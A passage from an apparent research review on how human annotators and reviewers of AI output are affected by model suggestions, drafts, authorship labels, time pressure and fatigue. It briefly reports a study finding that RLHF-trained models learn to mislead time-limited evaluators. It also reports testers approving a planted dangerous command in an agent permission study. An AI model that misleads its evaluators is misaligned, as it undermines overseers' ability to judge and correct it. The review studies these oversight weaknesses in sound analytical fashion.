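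The type of error made the largest difference to how often annotators caught it. They caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. On one table, only 21% of annotators accepted a correct suggestion because seeing why it was right took specialist knowledge.

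Annotators spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one. A developer could not have found the errors they missed by looking for hurried answers, because they spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), and their own right and wrong verdicts both took 55 seconds.

Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy across annotators. But in a regression that divided annotators into four groups by time, slower annotators were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also overcorrected more. A few people taking long breaks could explain the difference, since extreme times can hide a correlation.

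Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so their results show which conditions make checking better or worse, but not whether people would have done better by finding the numbers themselves.

### Highlighted errors in translations

A model can also point out possible mistakes while a person gives the overall verdict. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested this with professional translators judging English-to-German translations. A program based on GPT-4 highlighted suspected errors. The translators could remove, change or add highlights, and then scored each segment of text from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the results with those from the same procedure without AI highlights.

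| | Without AI highlights | With AI highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between an annotator's first and repeated scores | 0.22 | 0.49 |

According to the abstract, the highlights halved the time per marked error, from 71 to 31 seconds. The time per segment fell by only about 10%, so most of this gain comes from the larger number of marked errors. The program had supplied most of those marks, an average of 1.51 per segment before any editing.

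The improvement in consistency may also come partly from the AI, since annotators who see the same highlights, like those who see the same suggested labels, can agree more even when the AI is wrong. Zouhar and colleagues argue that automation bias (blind acceptance of AI suggestions) cannot explain the more consistent scores, because people alone assigned them. This argument is not convincing, because the highlights could affect the scores indirectly. The researchers themselves suggest that the average score fell by 5 points because the highlights drew attention to faults.

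They also measured how reliably a small sample of segments reproduced the full dataset's ranking of translation systems. With samples of 10 segments, the order of two systems matched in 84.4% of comparisons when people had highlights and in 81.9% when they did not. The GPT-4 program alone reached 85.7%, but the researchers point out that it acts as a single annotator, so disagreement between annotators does not affect its results. A method can therefore score well on this test even if its annotations are inaccurate.

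Better evidence of a real improvement comes from a separate set of detailed human judgements of the same translations. Scores given with highlights correlated with those judgements more closely than unaided scores did.

To check whether annotators still looked for errors themselves, the researchers put nonsense into some translations and left it unhighlighted. Annotators who were given AI highlights marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without highlights. But they scored the damaged translation lower than the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for those without. These results do not suggest that annotators blindly accepted the AI's highlights, but those who had them still failed to mark nearly three in ten of these obvious errors.

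Those misses also weaken the study's argument that the AI overlooks few errors. When the AI highlighted nothing in a segment, annotators left it unmarked 88% of the time, which the researchers take as confirmation. But some annotators may not have searched text that the AI hadn't highlighted.

The highlights may also have favoured the AI's own model family. A translation system based on GPT-4 came first both in the program's ranking and in the ranking by people who saw its highlights. Zouhar and colleagues treat this as a sign of bias and suggest using two different models to generate highlights, though the system may have deserved first place.

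### Showing reviewers a model's reasoning

AI critiques and explanations give reviewers more information, but they can also persuade them of something false. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) varied what reviewers saw while fact-checking responses from Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The reviewers were split into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw two opposing AI arguments.

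The researchers focused on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, on which its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time. Only the display that showed search results and quoted evidence, without reasoning or a verdict, significantly improved people's accuracy. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, it raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences the AI had misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

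Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to between 84% and 86% where the AI was right. But where the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse than if they had worked alone, so there was no clear gain overall. Showing only the verdict, with no reasoning or confidence score, did not cause a statistically significant loss. The opposing arguments neither helped nor misled people, and Jain and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have ignored them.

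Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences in a later round with the same pool of reviewers, who had by then practised the task. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7%. Showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, now cut the odds of a right answer by about 27%. A display that helps new annotators could therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

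*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem across a wider range of tasks. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. One form of help listed up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, with a short rationale for each. The other used Gemini to split the question into smaller ones and fill in the answers it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer among three people.

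| Form of help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model alone was wrong | Accuracy where the model alone was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people became much less useful as a check on the model. Without help, they were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. With Sonnet's candidate answers, that share fell to about 7%. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with the smaller questions.

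People still often missed Sonnet's mistakes when they could choose from a list of candidates. On a set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so deference to its ranking cannot explain this. The wrong candidate may have looked more plausible or come with a better rationale.

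Dividing up questions was supposed to leave people the parts the model was uncertain about. But on questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so most reviewers had no blanks to complete and spent their time checking the model's work.

Shi and colleagues describe their comparison as observational, so differences between the people or sessions in each condition may have contributed to the results. The quality of the help also varied. Candidate answers reduced accuracy by 26.3 points on one fact-checking dataset, where the assistant could not search the web, but improved it by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias and fairness. These results don't settle whether AI help is useful in general, but they suggest that average accuracy is a poor way to judge it.

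*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results from an experiment with real court filings. People checked whether the filings met the requirements for a default judgment, which a plaintiff can win when the defendant does not respond. An AI assistant that provided citations raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut reviewing time by about 26%. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that evidence is useful, but the experiment did not test whether the citations caused the gain.

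Even when reviewers notice an error, the interface may not record a correction. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own ratings only 21% of the time after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct rating. A developer who stored only the experts' final ratings would lose many of their objections.

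How likely an objection is to be right also depends on the model's error rate. Suppose an AI system is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers object at the rates in *EduPanel*. In 1,000 ratings, they would object to 22 of the 50 errors and to 95 of the 950 correct ratings. More than four in five objections would be mistaken, so training the system to give the opposite answer after each one would do more harm than good.

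### Who supposedly wrote the answer

Reviewers may check an answer differently depending on where they think it came from. In *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 40 people without medical backgrounds rated their trust in answers to health questions. The researchers labeled each answer as written by a human or an AI, and swapped the labels between participants. Average trust was 3.80 out of 5 with the human label and 3.67 with the AI label.

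This 0.13-point gap was smaller than the effect of who had actually written the answers. Participants gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 3.85 and the health professionals' answers 3.62. Eye-tracking suggested that the labels also affected how people read. Participants looked more at an answer's text when it was labeled as AI, and more at the label itself when it was labeled as human.

A larger experiment found that authorship labels can affect how well people spot bad reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Each person saw one kind of label throughout, or none. Comments with fallacies scored 3.35 out of 5 when labeled as human-written, 2.53 when labeled as AI-written, and 2.40 with no label. Comments without fallacies received similar ratings under every label.

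The human label seems to have made people less critical, since the AI label produced about the same ratings as no label. A label saying that a human had written the comment with AI assistance had the same effect as the human label, with an average rating of 3.37 for fallacies. People who saw either of these labels also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28. Nahar and colleagues suggest that these participants relied more on mental shortcuts.

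These source labels identify who wrote the text. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment instead attributed suggested annotations to AI, which made little difference. Source labels should matter less in ordinary preference comparisons, where annotators usually know that both responses come from models. They are a greater risk when people review a mixture of human and AI writing, because labeling a text as human-written could lead reviewers to accept mistakes they would otherwise catch.

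### Approving an agent's actions

Reviewers of an AI agent's work approve its actions as well as check its answers. A coding agent, which writes and runs software, may ask for permission before it deletes a file or installs a program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

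The 97% approval rate does not show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if only 3% of requests deserved refusal. The comparison with plans is not a fair test either, since users may reject a safe plan because they want something different.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

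Repeated requests may have worn down the testers' attention, but the decline could also reflect which testers reached 50 requests. People who approve requests without reading them may get through more, so they could make up a larger share of that group. The testers were also working in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose, and might have taken more care on a real project. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with automated checks, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. Even so, the actual detection rate could be well above the measured 13.6% and manual approval would still not look like a dependable safeguard.

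If a developer had used the approvals from this experiment as training data, 86% of the dangerous commands would have been labeled as acceptable.

Many users avoid deciding whether to approve each action. Anthropic reports that 62% have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may still be supervising the work as a whole instead of judging each step.

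Other failures come from what the request leaves out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make its consequences clear. The reports include only cases that caused trouble, so they cannot show how often approvals go wrong, but they show why closer attention is not always enough. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine and shows the user only the command, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

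In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they also cared whether an action matched their request and whether they could undo it. A screen that shows only a command and an approve button provides neither piece of information.

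## Model-written drafts and fine-tuning demonstrations

Unlike an approval, which adds only one click to the training data, a demonstration adds all the text the annotator submits. If the annotator starts from a model's draft, the model may have written most of that text.

### Writing, editing and choosing

InstructGPT's contractors wrote their demonstrations from scratch, as did the annotators for *Llama 2* (2023), an earlier Meta model, who were told to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness on risky requests. Some developers still work this way. For *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), more than 50 employed graduates wrote both the prompts and the answers by hand, and new annotators trained for four weeks. Text written from scratch contains the writers' own habits and mistakes.

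Annotators can also choose among model-written responses. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, an early relative of ChatGPT, partly on model responses that annotators had rated 7 out of 7, according to *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023). Annotators who only choose a response add no words of their own, so a phrase that appears in every response ends up in the training data whichever one they pick.

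A third method is to edit a draft. An editor can fix anything, but leaving a sentence alone takes less effort than rewriting it.

### Where developers have used edited responses

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an editing step after each preference comparison. Annotators improved the response they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to fix. Meta then ranked the edited version first, the chosen response second and the rejected one last.

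These rankings went into preference training, not SFT, but Meta added a term to its DPO loss that rewarded the model for reproducing the preferred response. When that response was an edited draft, the model learned to imitate it, much as it would a demonstration.

Annotators also edited drafts when Meta taught Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine. They compared two messages and edited one if both had major problems. Meta had already trained the model on synthetic examples to reduce the amount of editing needed, but this also meant that annotators wrote less of the final text.

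Most of the answers in Llama 3's supervised fine-tuning data came straight from a model. For prompts collected from annotators, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 responses and picked the best with a reward model, so the annotator choices used to train that model still influenced the result. In the early rounds, the data contained too many emojis and exclamation points, and Meta had to limit overused phrases such as "I'm sorry".

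*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of edited responses released by the chipmaker Nvidia. One group of annotators wrote feedback on model responses, and another group edited 14,461 of the responses to follow it. The researchers left out responses that most annotators found perfect. They also left out those that most found unhelpful, because these needed complete rewriting. Editing made coding answers about a third longer and changed the length of other kinds of answer by fewer than 100 characters on average.

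Some early editors ignored the feedback and followed their own ideas. A sample of these bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average because, according to Wang and colleagues, deleting is easier than writing.

Nvidia used the data to train a separate model that edits drafts. That model often returned the draft unchanged, although the human editors had not done so. The researchers suspect that supervised fine-tuning taught it to copy the draft. Human editors kept most of each draft's opening words, so a model that copies predicts most words correctly.

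### A light edit, word by word

Suppose a user asks how altitude affects cooking pasta, and a model drafts this answer:

> Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains because the air pressure is lower. At 3,000 metres it boils at about 90°C, so your pasta will be ready sooner. It's important to note that cooking times may vary.

The mistake is "sooner", because pasta cooks more slowly in cooler water. A careful annotator changes it to "later" and submits the answer. The other 38 words are still the model's, including the stock phrase "It's important to note", and the answer still doesn't tell the user to boil the pasta for longer. A hurried annotator might tidy the last sentence and miss the mistake, in which case the model learns the mistake too.

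If we treat each word as one unit, SFT's push on a word's score is 1 minus the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose the model being trained wrote the draft, and it gives each kept word a probability of 0.9 and the correction, "later", a probability of 0.05. The push is then 0.95 on "later" and 0.1 on each kept word. "Later" gets the strongest push of any word, but the 38 kept words together get 3.8, four times as much. The model learns the correction and also becomes more likely to repeat its old phrasing.

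If a different model wrote the draft, its phrases would probably start out less likely under the model being trained, so training would raise their probability more. The trained model would then pick up some of the other model's style.

If a developer paired the edited answer with the original, DPO would concentrate on the correction, because the text before the changed word is the same in both answers and cancels out. But the stock phrase also appears in both answers, so training on the pair would do almost nothing to discourage it.

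### Training on improved drafts

Researchers could measure the effect directly by having some annotators write answers from scratch and others edit drafts for the same prompts, then training a model on each set. Such experiments appear scarce.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted the passages they liked and disliked in 277 responses from a small Llama model and explained why. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages.

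SFT on the improved responses did not help. The resulting model had an Elo score of 1377 based on human evaluators' choices, compared with 1383 for the original. When the researchers then trained the SFT model to prefer each improved response to its first draft, the score rose to 1612. At that score, the model would be expected to win about 79% of comparisons against the model that had only SFT.

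This fits the pasta example, in which SFT mostly reinforces what the model already writes and a preference pair isolates the change. But 277 examples may have been too few for SFT to work. CH-Wang and colleagues also had the model do the rewriting, and they didn't train a comparison group on answers people wrote from scratch.

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) tested the reverse arrangement, in which language models edited human-written solutions. Training on the edited solutions raised accuracy slightly, but only to the level of the baseline model.

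### Opinions that come with the suggestions

There is more evidence on how drafts change what people write. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Suggestions appeared whenever people paused, and writers could accept them word by word.

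Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. The researchers report that people with the supportive assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the supportive assistant raised the share of positive sentences from 28% to about 44%, rather than to the 57% that a ratio of probabilities would imply.

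Participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and accepted only 11.5% in full from the assistant. The assistant's influence was greatest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as strong among those who took four to six minutes. Its suggestions were slanted, but only 10% of people who shared its opinion and 30% of those who didn't found them unbalanced.

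Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave their model a strong slant, so an ordinary drafting model would probably move opinions less. It could still cause systematic error by moving many annotators in the same direction.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this influence works. They interviewed 19 people who had used a similar assistant and reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their figures are not an independent replication. Many interviewees had stopped looking for their own ideas and instead asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion. They often reworded what they accepted but kept the point. One described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Others rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so the suggestion still determined their topic.

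Developers would therefore underestimate a draft's influence if they measured it by counting the words that survive editing. About 31% of the average assisted post came from the assistant, but writing time fell by only 7.5%, from 269 seconds to about 249. Bhat and colleagues attribute the small saving to the time people spent reading suggestions.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in two further experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Both the posts and the answers to a later survey moved towards the AI's position. Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift in their attitudes, as Williams-Ceci explained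 in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people relied less on autocomplete after seeing a summary of the AI's supposed values. Relying on it less may not remove its influence, since even rejected suggestions can steer a writer.

### Style and cultural detail

Drafts can also change what people write when nobody has deliberately biased the model. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts, including one about a favourite festival and an email asking for leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the first festival it suggested was always Christmas.

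The suggestions supplied 53% of the text that Indian participants wrote with AI and 42% of the text that Americans did. They also made the two groups' writing harder to tell apart. A classifier identified the writer's country for 90.6% of unaided texts and 83.5% of assisted ones. For the emails, where participants were not asked about food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger group would have been right for about 55% of the assisted emails, so the classifier could detect little of the original difference. The 60% figure is uncertain because there were only 65 assisted emails.

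Much of the change was a loss of detail. One essay about Diwali written without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one written with suggestions called the festival "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations". An annotator checking the second essay for mistakes would find nothing wrong with that phrase.

Translators have edited machine drafts for much longer, a practice called post-editing. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared post-edited translations with ones people wrote from scratch. One measure was lexical variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Variety was 1.2% to 4.8% lower in the post-edited translations across six comparisons, and 2.9% to 10.9% lower in raw machine output. For English subtitles translated into German, editing closed about two-thirds of the gap.

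These comparisons are imperfect. Volunteers wrote the subtitle translations from scratch, while professionals did the post-editing. In another dataset, the human translators worked from the Czech originals, while the machines worked from translations of them.

Better drafts may influence the final text more. In the subtitle data, newer neural systems translated more accurately than older statistical ones, but post-edited neural drafts had less variety. By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that suggestions raised the variety of Indian participants' vocabulary to the Americans' level. Both results would make sense if drafts pull writers towards the model's own level of variety. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) notes that researchers know less about how post-editing affects the style of drafts from large language models.

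### The case for drafts

Drafts can make the final text more accurate. Toral cites many studies in which post-edited translations had about as many mistakes as unaided ones, or fewer. In one, a 2009 study of a software manual, evaluators rated the post-edited translations higher for accuracy but lower for style. When asked for their favourite, they chose the unaided translation 63% of the time. A developer might accept worse style in exchange for accuracy in demonstrations about software, but probably not in creative writing.

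In a small test for *LLMberjack* (2026), four annotators refined conversations with and without a language model's help. Evaluators compared 32 pairs and generally preferred the assisted versions, though the model sometimes added repetitive interjections.

Doctors' replies to patients provide evidence from real work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that AI replies often matched or beat clinicians' own for clarity and adequate information. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which access to drafts made replies longer but no quicker to write. In the examples, physicians made substantive edits but kept the drafts' pleasantries, just as the annotator kept the stock phrase in the pasta answer.

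Experts can also ignore a draft. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of 919 messages, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only about a quarter of all messages. They knew their patients and had something specific to say, whereas an annotator answering a stranger's question may have less reason to replace the draft.

Editors seem better at correcting errors in a draft than at noticing omissions. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, it warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. Editing can also remove useful content. In *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, summaries produced jointly by people and a language model were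 more factually consistent than the model's first versions, but they were shorter and left out more information.

### Chatbot use that nobody asked for

Some annotators create their own drafts by pasting the task into a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise AI text.

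That estimate is now dated, because both chatbots and people's habits have changed since. It also covers only one platform and a task that suits chatbots especially well. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that workers have an incentive to use chatbots because they earn more by finishing faster. Nvidia banned language models when it collected feedback for HelpSteer3, but the ban alone does not show how many annotators complied.

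A developer who supplies a model-written draft can compare it with the final answer and see which words the annotator changed. If an annotator secretly uses a chatbot, the developer has only the final answer and may count it as written from scratch. Recording keystrokes can reveal pasted text, but an annotator who retypes the chatbot's answer is harder to catch.

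## Time limits, effort and fatigue

Annotators who earn a fixed fee per task have a reason to hurry, whether or not they use a chatbot. But labels may also look hurried because the workflow imposes a deadline, because annotators choose to work quickly, or because their judgement declines over a long session. Only experiments that set how long annotators spend on a task can show that time changed the labels. If careful people tend to work slowly, slow annotators will be more accurate even if extra time would not help the others.

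### Deadlines set by researchers

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether more time helps people resist wrong advice from an AI. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course, based on ten facts such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, the workers judged 36 students with the AI's prediction on the screen. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Each worker completed four blocks in random order, one each at 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per student.

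Workers rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions only about 10% of the time, however long they had. Extra time therefore seems to have helped them spot errors without making them more sceptical in general. The size of the effect is uncertain: the 95% confidence interval for the effect over the full range of times is 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

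Workers also had to wait until the time ran out before moving on, so they gained nothing by answering early. People can finish early under an ordinary deadline, so extending one might help less.

A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. People had three facts about each student that the AI lacked, so they sometimes had good reason to overrule it. One group had 25 seconds per student and no AI. Another had 17.5 seconds with the AI's predictions, and a third had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. All the groups were right 61% to 62% of the time.

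When the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, people who saw the prediction for 25 seconds were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for those who had 17.5 seconds. People with 25 seconds and no AI were right 61.8% of the time, so seeing the prediction lowered accuracy far more than the extra time raised it. Accuracy rose to 43.8% in a group that was also told when the AI's confidence was low, but no group saw the confidence without the matching change in time, so the two effects can't be separated.

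Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) used gentler pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give imaginary aliens. In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 316 people to work with or without countdown timers. One timer covered the 20-minute session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran out, the number turned red, but people could carry on.

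| Help from the AI | Seconds per puzzle, no timers → timers | Accuracy score | Followed the AI when it was wrong or second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | – |
| Advice shown before the decision | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

When the advice was on the screen from the start, accuracy fell by only 3 points because the AI was usually right. But people followed its poor advice much more often, which matters more if their job is to catch its mistakes. Among people who first answered without advice, this rise was smaller and could be due to chance.

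Deadlines can reduce reliance on AI as well as increase it. Swaroop and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people answered first, saw the AI's advice and then had limited time to revise. Shortening that time usually made them rely on the advice less. A plausible reason is that people in a hurry do whatever is quickest, which may be accepting the AI's answer or keeping their own, depending on the interface.

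In the researchers' first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Reliance on poor advice shown before the decision rose from 51% without timers to 56% with them, which was not a significant increase. But people kept working faster after a timer disappeared, so the untimed blocks were not a reliable baseline. The same carry-over may have reduced the differences in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment. It also suggests that a developer who removes a timer could see little change at first.

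No experiment appears to have randomly varied how much time annotators get to compare two chatbot responses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that evaluators working under time limits approved more wrong answers after a model had been trained on human feedback, but the study did not vary the limits.

### How fast the responses appear

The evidence is better on a different kind of timing, the speed at which responses appear on the screen. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied votes on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. In March 2026, the site began reusing some stored answers to save money. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random between showing a stored answer and generating a new one. New answers appeared gradually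 as the model wrote them, typically over about 4 seconds, while stored ones appeared in full in a fraction of a second.

When visitors picked a winner between a stored answer and a new one, the stored answer won only 22% of the 474 votes, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.3 in the Bradley-Terry model. The quality of the text cannot explain the gap, because the 265 texts that received votes in both forms won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Visitors were also more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect when it appeared all at once.

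People may assume that less work went into an instant answer, or they may find gradual text easier to follow. The votes fit both explanations. A longer wait by itself helped little, if at all. Among answers that appeared gradually, taking twice as long raised the chance of winning by at most 1.4 percentage points.

The sample is unusual because ten prompts account for 62% of the answers that could have been replaced by stored ones. Many were simple questions, such as asking for the capital of France. But the penalty was larger for long answers (48 points) than for short ones (19 points), so trivial questions don't seem to be the cause. When both answers were stored, each side won about half the time. The bias is therefore mainly a risk when a site delivers one model's answers differently from another's. A reward model trained on those votes could then reward features of the text when voters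 were reacting to how it appeared.

### The time annotators choose

Annotators who set their own pace work at very different speeds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. At a fixed fee per pair, the fastest would earn nearly four times as much per hour as the slowest.

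Fast work can be careful. One of the quicker annotators was a professional reader, and leaving out that person's answers changed the overall result about as much as leaving out a much slower annotator's. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), where people tried to spot fake social media profiles, time spent on a profile was a poor predictor of accuracy. In the emissions experiment described earlier, right and wrong verdicts also took equally long. Timing records can identify someone who accepts suggestions in under a second, but they are much less useful for judging everyone else.

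### Response time as a measure of preference

Some researchers use the time a person takes to choose between two responses to estimate how strongly they prefer the one they chose, which the vote alone doesn't show. This method draws on an idea from psychology that people gather noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough. This happens sooner when the difference between the options is larger, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference.

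Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, build on a simple version of this theory. Count each choice of response A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. If everyone needs the same amount of evidence, which the formula sets to 1, then:

strength of preference = average choice / average decision time

Here are the theory's predictions for two pairs of responses, with time in arbitrary units:

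| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True strength of preference for A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of people choosing A | 98.2% | 99.97% |
| Average choice | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Average decision time | 0.48 | 0.25 |

If people prefer option A with a strength of 2 in one pair and 4 in another, 100 votes on each pair would give A about 98 wins in the first and 100 in the second, a difference that could easily be luck. But people decide almost twice as fast on the second pair, and dividing the average choice by the average decision time recovers the strengths of 2 and 4.

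This approach is weaker for chatbot responses because decision time must exclude reading time. If reading adds 1 unit to the time for each pair and the developer does not subtract it, the estimated strengths become 0.65 and 0.80, and most of the difference disappears. Sawarni and colleagues designed a method that is less sensitive to such errors, and it beat learning from choices alone on synthetic and partly synthetic data. They acknowledge that reading time may depend on the text, which makes it harder to subtract.

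*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theory to find the average preference of a group that disagrees. If six people slightly prefer A and four strongly prefer B, a vote favours A even though the average preference may favour B. Response times can reveal the average preference without identifying anyone. But the method assumes that all annotators are equally cautious, so someone who rushes would look like someone with strong opinions, and paying per task could lead many annotators to rush. The test on real data used choices between smaller payments sooner and larger payments later, which take much less reading than chatbot responses.

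Response times have so far given disappointing results on real preference data. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by comparing each annotator's times only with that annotator's other times. With simulated response times, the method matched standard training with 61% to 83% as much data. With real times from MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowd workers, it performed poorly. Using agreement between annotators to measure preference strength worked better, raising the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 points.

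The interface may have caused this problem. MultiPref's annotators also rated separate qualities and justified their choices, so the recorded time covered much more than the decision. A strict deadline would cut off the slow responses that are supposed to indicate weak preferences. Echenique and colleagues urge developers to record response times, which standard preference datasets generally leave out. Recording them takes little effort, but they will be hard to interpret unless the interface times the choice separately from the reading and the other questions.

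### Decline over a session

Average accuracy can hide fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines a dataset in which each annotator labelled 200 images in a row, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. These annotators are not typical, because the researchers chose them for their large changes in accuracy.

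Studies of larger groups differ on how common such declines are. In *Social Turing Tests*, everyone sped up as they went on, but accuracy fell only among crowd workers, not experts. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the quality of crowd workers' work stayed consistent over long periods. One reason may be that workers can stop when they get tired.

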